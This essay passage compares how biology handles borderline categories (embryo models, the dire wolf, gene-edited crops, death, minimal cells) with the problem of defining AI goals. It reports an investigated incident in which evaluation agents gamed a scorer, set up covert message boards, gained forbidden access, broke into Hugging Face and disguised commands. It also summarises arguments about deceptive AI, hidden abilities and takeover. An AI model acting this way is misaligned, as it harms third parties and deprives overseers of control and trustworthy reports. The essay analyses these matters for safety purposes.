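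Alexander Meissner and Rudolf Jaenisch tried the method in mice in 2005. The altered eggs grew into balls of cells that failed to implant in the uterus but yielded stem cells. The result showed that the method could work, but it could not settle the dispute, because both sides had expected it. To meet the objection, supporters also proposed a second version, in which the altered egg would turn directly into something like a stem cell and skip the earliest embryonic stage.

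The dispute over whether Hurlbut's product would be an embryo was still unsettled in 2007. It lost most of its practical importance that year because researchers turned human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs.

### Embryo models and the missing tissue

The trophoblast also mattered to a rule on embryo models that the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) adopted in 2021. Researchers make these models by growing pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body, until they arrange themselves like part or all of an early embryo. Blastoids imitate the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the uterus, while gastruloids imitate some of what happens after implantation. Researchers can use such models to study stages of pregnancy that they can hardly observe otherwise.

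The 2021 rule divided embryo models into two classes. Integrated models contained the embryo's own cells and its supporting tissues, including trophoblast, and researchers needed a specialist committee's approval to make them. Non-integrated models lacked some of those tissues, and researchers usually only had to report them. The society reasoned that a model with all the tissues might be able to keep developing as an embryo does.

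In *Stem cell-based embryo models*, Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025) explain why the society's working group recommended dropping the distinction after four years. Laboratories had made models that skipped the blastocyst stage but still formed organized structures, such as the primitive streak, which marks the future axis of the body. Some did this without trophoblast. Similar models made from mouse cells had developed the beginnings of a heart. Even gastruloids could form complex structures when researchers supplied the chemical signals that the missing tissues would normally send. The distinction was based on which tissues a model contained, so it missed models that reached a similar result in another way.

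Some fairly advanced models qualified for the lighter review, much as if someone had designed them to get around the rule. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the speed of the science and do not accuse anyone of evasion. When the society wrote the rule, it had only a few published models to go by, mostly from mice.

The ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025) retired the terms "integrated" and "non-integrated". A specialist committee must now review every organized, three-dimensional model of a human embryo, with scrutiny proportionate to its complexity. Researchers have to explain why a simpler model would not be enough and set a time limit in advance. The working group also proposed exempting flat cultures, which researchers previously had to report, so the revision tightened some rules and loosened another. The ISSCR's *Glossary* still lists "non-integrated",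 with a note that scientists used the term from 2021 to 2025.

The society also prohibits putting any human embryo model into a uterus, and in 2025 it banned growing one toward viability in an artificial system. These bans apply however simple the model is, so even if a committee misjudges how closely a model resembles an embryo, it won't permit the outcome that worries people most.

The new rule exempts three-dimensional systems that model one stage or one structure without the continuous development of an embryo model. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, find it unclear when such a system becomes embryo-like enough to need full review. They also note that committees normally review one protocol at a time. A laboratory might develop a trophoblast tissue under one exempt protocol and a model of the uterine lining under another, and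 the specialist committee might hear of the work only when someone combines them with an embryo model. Lewis and Holm worry about accidental delay rather than deliberate evasion, and they suggest that researchers consult the committee as soon as they plan such a combination. AI evaluators face the same problem when they test a predictor on its own and someone later builds an agent around it.

### A definition that nobody may test

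National laws differ even on whether a perfect embryo model would be an embryo. Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond integration*, compare the laws and expert recommendations of several countries, including these:

| Source of the rule or recommendation | Would a model that could develop like an embryo count as one? |
|---|---|
| Australian law | Yes, if it is a whole structure that could reach the primitive-streak stage |
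| Dutch law in force when they wrote | Yes, if it has the potential to develop into a human being |
| UK Code of Practice | Yes, once it would very likely develop fully in a human host |
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics (UK) | No for regulation, even if scientists can't tell the two apart |
| Conseil d'orientation (France) | No, because of its origin and purpose |

The first three depend on a model's potential. Testing that potential directly would mean transferring the model to a woman's uterus to see whether a child is born, which the rules are meant to prevent. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect signs, which are unreliable even for ordinary embryos. Luijkx and colleagues cite a live-birth rate of 54.5% in patients under 35 who received a single IVF embryo, although embryologists had picked those embryos for their quality.

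"Potential" is also ambiguous. Luijkx and colleagues find three meanings: that something could become a person in the right circumstances, that it is likely to, or that it has an inner disposition to do so. An embryo left in a dish past the time when it could implant has no potential in the first sense but may still have it in the third, much as an astronaut still has the capacity to breathe when her spacesuit fails.

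A definition of goals could have the same weakness. Suppose a developer counts a system as having a dangerous goal if it would seize power when given a real opportunity. The definition is clear enough, but the developer can't safely provide that opportunity. Simulated opportunities, like studies in animals, are a substitute, and they are useful to the extent that the system behaves the same way in simulation as it would in reality.

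Some bioethicists have proposed watching for tipping points, such as an embryo model that develops in the laboratory just as an embryo does, or an equivalent animal model that leads to a live birth. Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, objects that the first sign comes too late, because researchers will already have made what they meant to avoid. The second works only if animal models always reach that point before human ones, and he sees no reason to assume they will.

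Holm also explains why existing embryo law offers so little guidance on embryo models. In most countries, the law was a compromise between people who wanted IVF research and people who thought embryos deserved protection. They agreed on a rule but not on the reasons for it. This worked well for IVF embryos, but it left no shared reasoning to apply to embryo models.

Dutch legislators are rewriting their legal definition of an embryo. According to an April amendment by Bikker and van Dijk (2026), in *Wijziging van de Embryowet naar aanleiding van de derde wetsevaluatie*, the government's bill would count some entities made from pluripotent stem cells as embryos. A second amendment, by van Dijk alone, would put them in a separate class of "embryo-like entities". The test would be whether the entity, if it developed through gastrulation (the formation of the main tissue layers), could reasonably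 be expected to acquire the same essential functions for further development as an embryo. This would replace an experiment that nobody is allowed to do with expert judgment, though experts may disagree. An amended bill reached the Senate in June 2026.

### The dire wolf

A maker may also want its product to count as a member of a category. In April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had read DNA from an ancient tooth and skull, made 20 edits to 14 genes in gray wolf cells, and cloned the edited cells to produce three white pups, which dog surrogates carried. Fifteen of the edits copied dire wolf variants.

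Colossal estimates that the gray wolf and dire wolf genomes are about 99.5% identical. A gray wolf's genome has roughly 2.4 billion letters, so the two differ at some 12 million of them. The pups are gray wolves if species are defined by ancestry, and a definition based on interbreeding can't be applied because there are no dire wolves to test them with. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, appealed instead to a morphological concept, on which an animal belongs to a species if it looks like a member. But Colossal had also chosen which traits to edit, concentrating on conspicuous ones such as size and coat, so it was choosing both the animal and the criterion for classifying it.

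The label brought the company worldwide publicity. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum welcomed the pups as a sign that innovation could do more for endangered species than regulation. This dispute has much larger consequences than most disputes over a wolf's name, because a government that believes it can recreate lost species has less reason to protect living ones.

Conservation scientists already had a criterion for judging substitutes for extinct species, which they call "proxies". In 2016 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global list of threatened species, had published principles for creating proxies, based on whether the substitute would restore an ecological role that the extinct species had filled. The IUCN's specialists on wild dogs and wolves replied to Colossal that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. They could reach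 this verdict without deciding which species concept was correct.

But the IUCN could not control what Colossal called its animals. Shapiro told *New Scientist* in May 2025 that the pups were gray wolves with 20 edits and that "dire wolves" was a colloquial name. By then, the public had already heard them called dire wolves.

### Twenty edits

The European Union can enforce its categories, but its rule on gene-edited plants shows how badly an old definition can fit a new technique. A 2001 directive regulates organisms whose genetic material people have altered in ways that don't occur naturally through mating or recombination. It exempts an older method, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record, which excluded gene editing. A plant with one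 precise change therefore needed a risk assessment and a label, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations might need neither.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed treating a gene-edited plant as equivalent to a conventional one if it differed from its parent by no more than 20 changes of certain kinds. For example, one change could insert or replace up to 20 letters of DNA at one place, or delete any number of them. Plants that met the test would be exempt from most of the rules for genetically modified organisms, which would save breeders a great deal of time and money. Shoppers who want to avoid such plants would lose the label on their food.

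The French food safety agency ANSES objected that the limits lacked a sound scientific basis and didn't account for what the changes do. One change can make a plant produce more of a toxin, while twenty others may have no effect. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that changes of these kinds and numbers also occur in conventional breeding, so the resulting plants pose similar risks. This is a good reason to treat them like conventionally bred plants, but it doesn't make 20 a natural boundary, and people can use the limit without believing that a plant with 21 changes is a different kind of thing.

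Breeders could also get around the limit by crossing plants. Under the 2023 proposal, the offspring of two qualifying plants would qualify as well. A breeder could make 20 edits in each of two plants, cross them, and get a qualifying plant with as many as 40. If the breeder made the same 40 edits directly, the plant would fail the test.

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025, leaving formal adoption for 2026. They kept the number of edits, which is easy to count, as a criterion for the lighter rules, but added exceptions based on a plant's traits. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide don't qualify, however few edits they have.

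### Would a true definition have helped?

These institutions might have avoided some of their trouble if biologists could have told them what an embryo, a species or a living thing really is. Abbott and Persson consider the prospects for defining life, now that researchers are trying to build cells from scratch. They would like a definition that laypeople and policymakers can use in public debate, alongside the technical ones that each field needs. They doubt that a list of necessary conditions will provide it, so they try the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Games, for example, resemble one another in many overlapping ways, though perhaps no single feature is shared by all games and found only in games.

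Abbott and Persson collected about 30 criteria for life from textbooks and research papers, such as growth, metabolism and having genes. They then judged which criteria each of 32 entities met. The entities ranged from humans and yeast to snowflakes and prions, and seven were ambiguous, including viruses, sperm and red blood cells. A clustering program separated most of the living things from most of the nonliving ones. It grouped viruses, which met 12 or 13 criteria, with the nonliving things, and sperm and red blood cells, which met 14 or 15, with the living ones.

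They also used a statistical method to predict whether each entity was alive. When they labeled all seven ambiguous cases as living, the method classified only 14 of the 32 entities correctly, while calling every entity alive would have been right for 24. When they labeled the seven as nonliving instead, two criteria, feeding and homeostasis (keeping a stable internal state), were enough to classify all 32 correctly.

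The entities were the same both times, and only seven labels had changed. A sharp criterion for life was available only after somebody had decided how to classify the hard cases. Abbott and Persson call their results preliminary, and another choice of entities or criteria could change them. Still, the results fit the history of the embryo rules, in which people had to decide how to treat a new object before they could write a definition that gave the right answer.

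Their results are less encouraging for objects that don't exist yet. Broad criteria such as order and adaptation were among the worst at separating the living from the nonliving entities in the study, though they should be the most useful for recognizing unfamiliar life. Existing synthetic cells are also a weak test of the criteria, because their makers have used living bacteria as templates.

### Stipulating and revising

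The ISSCR and the EU each set a criterion by decision and changed it when it worked badly. Doctors and legislators have handled the criteria for death in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to distrust defining life this way. If someone decrees that only carbon-based things can be alive, silicon-based life becomes impossible by definition, and people who find this implausible will not change their minds. The objection is much weaker against a rule for reviewing research, since a committee can ask for a safety review without claiming to know what an embryo essentially is.

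The other two cases fit the pattern less well. The argument over altered nuclear transfer ended because a new technique made it unimportant, and the IUCN's criterion for the dire wolf had no legal force. The cases still show that designed borderline cases aren't unique to AI, and nobody had to wait for a theoretical definition in any of them. But they don't show that institutions can always manage such cases.

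AI regulators have begun to do the same. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and lets the Commission change the figure. Like the limit of 20 edits, this threshold is a checkable substitute for a danger that officials can't measure directly, and a developer can stay just below it.

How well biology's practice would work for goals depends partly on how fast the borderline cases change. The ISSCR took four years to replace its distinction, and the EU's 2001 definition was still causing problems more than two decades later. These delays were tolerable because laboratories and breeders produce new kinds of objects fairly slowly. An AI developer can train and modify many systems during such a delay, and each training run can push a system toward whatever a criterion doesn't cover.

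What a regulator can inspect also matters. A committee overseeing stem-cell research can ask which cells went into a stem-cell model, and a plant breeder can list the gene edits. AI developers can likewise disclose how they trained a system, so a regulator could set rules for training, such as a ban on rewarding a predictor for the effects of its predictions. A rule against particular goals is harder to enforce because the developer may not know which goals the training produced.

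## Can alignment correct its mistakes as biology did?

Naturalists who included separate creation in their idea of a species were wrong for generations, but their successors could correct the mistake because the plants and animals were still there to study. Some alignment researchers doubt that anyone will get a similar chance with a powerful AI system, because people who are wrong about its goals may lose the ability to correct the mistake. If they are right, alignment may not be able to rely on correction over time, one of the four ways biologists managed without definitions.

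### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the best-known version of the argument in 2022. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the essay, he accepts that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, because everyone survives when those systems fail. But a more capable system might, for example, be able to break into other people's computers and use them to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky expects a system that capable to kill everyone if it has the wrong goals, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. Developers would have to get alignment right the first time they ran a system at that level, which he calls the first critical try.

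Yudkowsky believes researchers would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares the present state of the field to early work on neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers then found that a much simpler function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, worked better. Yudkowsky fears that developers will still be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids when the critical try comes.

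He would accept a powerful system that did something important with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument doesn't depend on the demand for worst-case guarantees, because a field that can't learn from its failures may fail to meet even a very low standard.

Yudkowsky argues that testing weaker systems may not reveal every problem, because some problems appear only above a certain level of ability. For example, a system has to understand a good deal about its training before it can behave well just to deceive its developers. He reasons that if this problem appears at a typical point, about half of the problems of superintelligent systems will first appear later. A system may also behave differently once it has a real chance to overpower its operators. Developers could try to provoke these problems early, but they would have to predict them, reproduce them,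 and find solutions that still worked on more powerful systems.

None of this requires an exact definition of intelligence or goals. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that people made fire before they understood combustion, and that a forest fire burns people whether or not they know any chemistry. But people learned to handle fire by getting burned many times, and no single fire ended the learning. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers lack this chance to learn from repeated failures. A definition of goals would matter here if it helped them succeed with fewer failures to learn from.

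### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that there is a critical try, but thinks people can learn about alignment from earlier failures. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding a network's internals that current methods don't meet. He also doubts that developers will face a sudden jump from weak systems to powerful ones, because they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. A system that hid its abilities while waiting for an opportunity would do badly in training, which rewards impressive work. Christiano therefore expects people to see slightly less capable systems before they see a decisively dangerous one.

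He thinks people can study deception in advance too. If developers fail to solve it, they won't live to face the later problems, and if they solve it, they can then study them. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about the order in which problems appear, but it assumes that developers can tell whether they have solved deception. A method that only taught systems to deceive more skillfully might look like a success.

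The two had considered a similar disagreement years earlier. When someone suggested treating the difficulty of alignment as an empirical question, Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test it before the "mission-critical stage". If simple systems misbehaved, an optimist could say that greater predictive power would fix the problem. Even if the optimist was right, Yudkowsky wasn't sure the world would last long enough for that to happen.

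Christiano shares part of this worry. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so it might keep building them until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. If he is right, developers mainly need a way to make themselves act on early warnings, which a definition of goals wouldn't provide.

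### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many tasks were impossible because agents could not get the flag through the specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs.

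Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task discovered on July 8 that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents later used this message board. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed the test's automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They started looking for ways to fool the scorer.

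About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They broke into its servers on July 11, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. They already had the flags and could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found a flag.

### How investigators identified a motive

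The investigators didn't begin by defining a goal. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the written reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, and to label each agent's apparent reasons. An agent could have several. Redwood Research's edition of the report gives these counts:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
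| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol judged that about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 mainly by solutions or records. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might have wanted the records for a purpose other than finding a solution.

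These results changed the explanation of the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers to help them pass the test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed the same, as she explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to fool the scorer. The results also qualify Levine's remark that another AI agent supplied the goal of hacking the site. No human supplied it, but only a quarter of the agents in the sample mentioned an assignment or a division of labor.

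The evidence for these motives is far from perfect. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had also carried out roughly 5% of the activity in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they ran one command while running another.

A definition of goals would not have removed these problems. To apply one, the investigators would have needed to vary the agents' circumstances, for example by giving them the scorer's code and seeing whether they lost interest in Hugging Face. But OpenAI had quarantined the main model involved, and the investigators couldn't run it to do such an experiment.

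Some of the ambiguity came from the concept of a goal. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing their tests to find out something useful for the others, and one observed that it had drifted from its original task into work for the "swarm". Whether that agent still had the goal of passing its test depends partly on what counts as a goal. OpenAI could shut down the message board without settling that question.

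### What the recovery shows

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident supports Christiano's view that developers can learn from failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot". The company had delayed its frontier training runs that used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). It was also isolating its test environments more strictly and expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning.

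It also identified four patterns behind the attack: agents cheated to get rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. For example, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Developers can respond by giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, which doesn't require a general account of goals.

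The weeks before the attack give more support to Yudkowsky's side. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a package store outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI paused some evaluations, blocked a route that agents had used to gain extra privileges, and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. It then resumed the evaluations, and the agents built another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI could repair its software and continue without correcting the agents' behavior, which is the institutional problem Christiano described.

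OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until July 19, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. The company could reconstruct events partly because the agents wrote down their reasoning and weren't trying very hard to hide from people. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Cotra warns that future groups of agents could hide their actions better, and she isn't sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. That forecast is her personal judgment, but her warning about concealment doesn't depend on the date.

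Developers can learn only from failures they discover and survive. Suppose half the failures of a type of system are obvious and half are hidden, and developers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the hidden ones. Out of 200 failures, they will know about 90 obvious ones and 10 hidden ones. If they then learn to prevent every obvious failure, they may think they have solved 90% of the problem when they have solved only half. To find more of the hidden failures, they would need better monitoring or deliberate tests.

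### Irreversible mistakes in biology

Biologists can't undo all their mistakes either. The dusky seaside sparrow lived in the marshes near Cape Canaveral, Florida, until people flooded and drained much of its habitat. By 1980, biologists could find only males. Conservationists mated some of them with females of another subspecies, Scott's seaside sparrow. They hoped to mate the female offspring with the surviving males to produce mostly dusky birds. The last pure dusky sparrow died in 1987.

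In 1989, John Avise and William Nelson reported that the dusky seaside sparrow's mitochondrial DNA was almost indistinguishable from that of other seaside sparrows on the Atlantic coast, while the Gulf coast birds belonged to a separate branch. Conservationists had bred the last dusky sparrows with Gulf coast birds, so they had apparently chosen the wrong relatives, and it was too late to try again. They could not have identified the dusky sparrow's closest relatives from a better definition of "subspecies", because that required genetic evidence they didn't have.

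The tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, fared better. For most of the twentieth century, officials treated all tuatara as one species. In 1990, Charles Daugherty and colleagues argued that those on North Brother Island were a separate species that conservation policy had neglected. Conservationists moved some of them to other islands to start new populations. In 2010, Jennifer Hay and colleagues re-examined the genetic evidence and reclassified all tuatara as one species.

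Taxonomists could easily reverse the split, and the new populations were still useful afterward. But if officials had wrongly lumped the animals together and let a distinct population die out, reclassifying it later would not have brought it back. When people are unsure how to classify something, they can sometimes risk the mistake that is easier to reverse. Here that meant protecting the island animals while biologists argued about them, although the money might have helped other animals.

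### When is a person dead?

Once doctors have removed a donor's organs, they can't correct a mistaken declaration of death. Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors usually declared death when heartbeat and breathing were absent. Mechanical ventilators then let them keep oxygen flowing to a person's heart after the brain had stopped working.

In 1968 a Harvard committee led by the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to show no response, movement or reflexes, and no breathing without the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity could help confirm the result. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can make a living brain appear dead. The committee said the old criteria kept hopeless patients on ventilators and caused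 controversy over transplants, but it didn't offer a theory of what death is.

In 1981, a US presidential commission recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under this law, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. Accepted medical standards determine which tests are used. The commission argued that without a working brain, the body is no longer an integrated organism.

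Critics pointed to bodies that remained alive in many other respects. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after her brain stopped functioning. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to such declarations. She remained on a ventilator there until 2018 and went through puberty. Some patients who test as brain-dead by all the usual methods still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control hormones. Under a literal reading of the 1981 law, these patients are alive. A 2023 guideline from several US medical societies allows doctors to declare them dead anyway.

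Another dispute concerns donors who die when their circulation stops. Doctors withdraw life support with the family's agreement, wait for the heart to stop, and usually wait about five more minutes before declaring death. Because organs deteriorate without blood, some surgeons then use a pump to restore circulation to them, sometimes restarting the heart inside the donor's body. They first block the arteries to the brain so that no blood reaches it.

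The American College of Physicians called for a pause in this practice in 2021. It objected that the loss of circulation can't have been irreversible if surgeons reversed it. Defenders reply that the loss need only be permanent, meaning that circulation won't resume by itself and nobody will restore it to the brain. Critics answer that the surgeons themselves make the loss permanent by blocking the arteries. Both sides can agree on how long the heart was stopped and which arteries the surgeons blocked, and still disagree about whether the donor was dead.

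Doctors can use evidence to judge whether a stopped heart might restart by itself. In 2021, Sonny Dhanani and colleagues reported on several hundred patients they had studied after doctors withdrew life support. The longest pause before the heart resumed activity was 4 minutes and 20 seconds. This finding helps doctors decide how long to wait, but it doesn't settle whether "irreversible" should mean "permanent".

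The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, tried to revise the 1981 act but stopped in 2023 because its members couldn't agree. That year, Canadian doctors adopted a guideline that defines death as the permanent cessation of brain function, which makes circulation elsewhere in the body less important. By then, doctors had been carrying out transplants for decades. They reduced the risk of mistakes by repeating tests, observing waiting periods, and keeping the transplant team out of the decision to declare death.

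A mistaken declaration of death is irreversible for the donor, but other doctors can still learn from it. The loss of the dusky sparrow didn't stop biologists from studying other birds. Yudkowsky worries about a mistake that would also prevent any further learning, and biology has had little experience with such mistakes. The closest case may be mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such bacteria might escape immune systems and predators and spread uncontrollably. Their warning didn't depend on whether mirror bacteria would count as alive. The scientists recommended against building mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

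### How certain does a developer need to be?

Suppose releasing an AI system brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss L if it isn't. If the chance that it is unsafe is p, the expected value of releasing it is (1 − p)B − pL. Not releasing it is worth zero. The developer should release it only if

p < B/(B + L).

If the loss is as large as the benefit, the chance of error must be below 50%. If the loss is 999 times as large, the chance of error must be below 0.1%.

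Developers might overlook a dangerous system because their concept of a harmful goal is vague and leaves something out, or because the system hid evidence of a goal they would have recognized as harmful. If the first error has a 0.3% chance, the second has a 0.4% chance, and the two never occur together, the total chance is 0.7%, seven times the limit. A perfect definition would still leave a 0.4% chance of error, and perfect evidence would leave 0.3%, both above the limit.

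The developer could also reduce the possible loss, for example by keeping the system contained and easy to shut down. If this lowered L from 999 to 99 times the benefit, the limit would rise to 1% and the original 0.7% would be acceptable. This works only if the containment is reliable, which it was not in OpenAI's tests.

Concepts and evidence are sometimes hard to separate. People can use a good definition to decide what evidence to look for, as doctors used the 1968 criteria to decide which tests to perform. But people can also gather useful evidence without a definition, as Dhanani and colleagues did by timing heart activity.

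### What if there isn't much time?

The rule assumes that nothing terrible happens if the developer waits. Yudkowsky thinks this is false. In MIRI's edition of his essay, he predicts that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it as well. Suppose there is a chance r that someone else will cause the same loss if the developer does nothing, and that releasing a safe system would prevent this. The developer should then release the system if

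p < (B + rL)/(B + L).

With a loss 999 times the benefit and a 10% chance that someone else causes it, the limit on acceptable risk rises from 0.1% to about 10%. This helps explain why someone who considers disaster almost certain would accept a very risky system. This reasoning is also dangerous, because every developer can use the others as an excuse. If releasing the system wouldn't stop anyone else, the limit goes back to 0.1%.

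Yudkowsky believes that a developer with a powerful aligned system would have to take drastic action to stop other developers. Christiano thinks aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by helping with alignment research and demonstrating the risks of unaligned systems. On his view, a developer has less reason to gamble everything on one system.

A short deadline gives researchers fewer chances to learn from failures, so they need to get more right by reasoning in advance. That is an argument for exact definitions. But definitions can take a long time to find, and one found after the critical try would be too late to help. Biologists still disagree about how to define species more than 160 years after the *Origin*.

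Whether it is better to work on conceptual or evidential errors depends on how much time there is. Suppose a project to define goals would remove the 0.3% chance of a conceptual error, but has only a 10% chance of finishing in time. On average, it reduces the risk by 0.03 percentage points. A project that is certain to halve the 0.4% chance of an evidential error is better, because it reduces the risk by 0.2 points. If a longer deadline gave the first project an 80% chance of finishing, it would reduce the risk by 0.24 points on average, making it slightly better than the second. People who think alignment depends on a definition therefore have an especially strong reason to want more time.

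Work without definitions also takes time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In July 2026, OpenAI approved restarting its experiments two days after opening the security investigation into its package store.

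## Are AI systems built objects or found ones?

OpenAI could rebuild its package store and restart its agents because its engineers had made everything involved, whereas Darwin had made none of the species he wrote about. Critics of the biological precedent can raise two objections based on this difference. The first is that makers know what they have made, so AI developers could settle on a definition of a goal and build systems to fit it, which naturalists could never do. The second is that makers have a duty to know what they have made. Nobody blames a naturalist for what a beetle does, but people would blame a company that released a dangerous AI system without finding out what it was aiming at.

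### What training decides

Someone who builds a thermostat chooses both the temperature it will keep and the mechanism that keeps it. The developers of a language model have less direct control. They choose its architecture (the number of layers of calculation and how they connect), the text it learns from, and the behavior that earns a reward. They may also describe the character they want it to have and use that document to write or grade training examples, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does with its Model Spec. But they don't choose the weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to improve the model's score in training. Many different sets of weights would score about equally well, and the developers get whichever one the process reaches.

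The goal that a system learns can therefore differ from the one its developers intend. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained character often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The character had been rewarded for reaching the coin, but heading right had earned the same reward, so training did not favor one goal over the other. Moving the coin in some training levels would have helped, but developers have to think of such a difference before they can train against it.

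A written statement of a model's intended character has the same weakness. An instruction to be honest affects the weights only through the examples and grades that developers derive from it. During training, an honest model may look the same as one that has learned what graders take for honesty.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. The comparison is fair for goals. Even a developer with an exact definition of a goal could shape the weights only through data and rewards, so the definition alone would not be enough to build the goal into the system.

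### A cell with unexplained parts

Biologists have also built something they didn't fully understand. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute designed the whole genome of a bacterium, JCVI-syn3.0, and made it chemically. They wanted the smallest genome that would let a cell grow in a rich nutrient medium, and they started from a synthetic copy of the 901-gene genome of a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*.

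In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) report that their first design, which drew mainly on what molecular biologists already knew, failed to produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes more thoroughly with transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome. If a cell grows normally with a transposon in the middle of a gene, it can do without that gene. The researchers also had to watch for pairs of genes that do the same job, because a cell may survive the loss of either one but not both. After four rounds of designing, building and testing, they had a working genome of 473 genes.

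Hutchison and colleagues could not say exactly what 149 of these genes did. Researchers could not assign 79 of them to even a broad category of function, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*. The designers had kept the genes because the cell died or grew poorly without them. Training similarly keeps whatever weights improve the score, whether or not anyone can explain why they do.

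Biologists have since explained many of the 149. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, looked for the missing functions as an engineer would, and work of this kind suggested that some of the genes do easily overlooked jobs, such as clearing away damaged proteins. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, estimate that about 15% of the genes were still unexplained when they began. They compared 56 unexplained proteins with known ones, partly by predicted shape, and proposed tentative functions for 16. Some of the answers are puzzling, since two genes that the cell apparently can't live without seem to code for disabled versions of bacterial toxins.

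The unexplained share has fallen from 31% to 15% or less in ten years, without anyone having to define life first. The researchers did need a criterion for calling a gene essential, which was that cells could not grow without it in a particular medium. The list of essential genes might change in a different medium.

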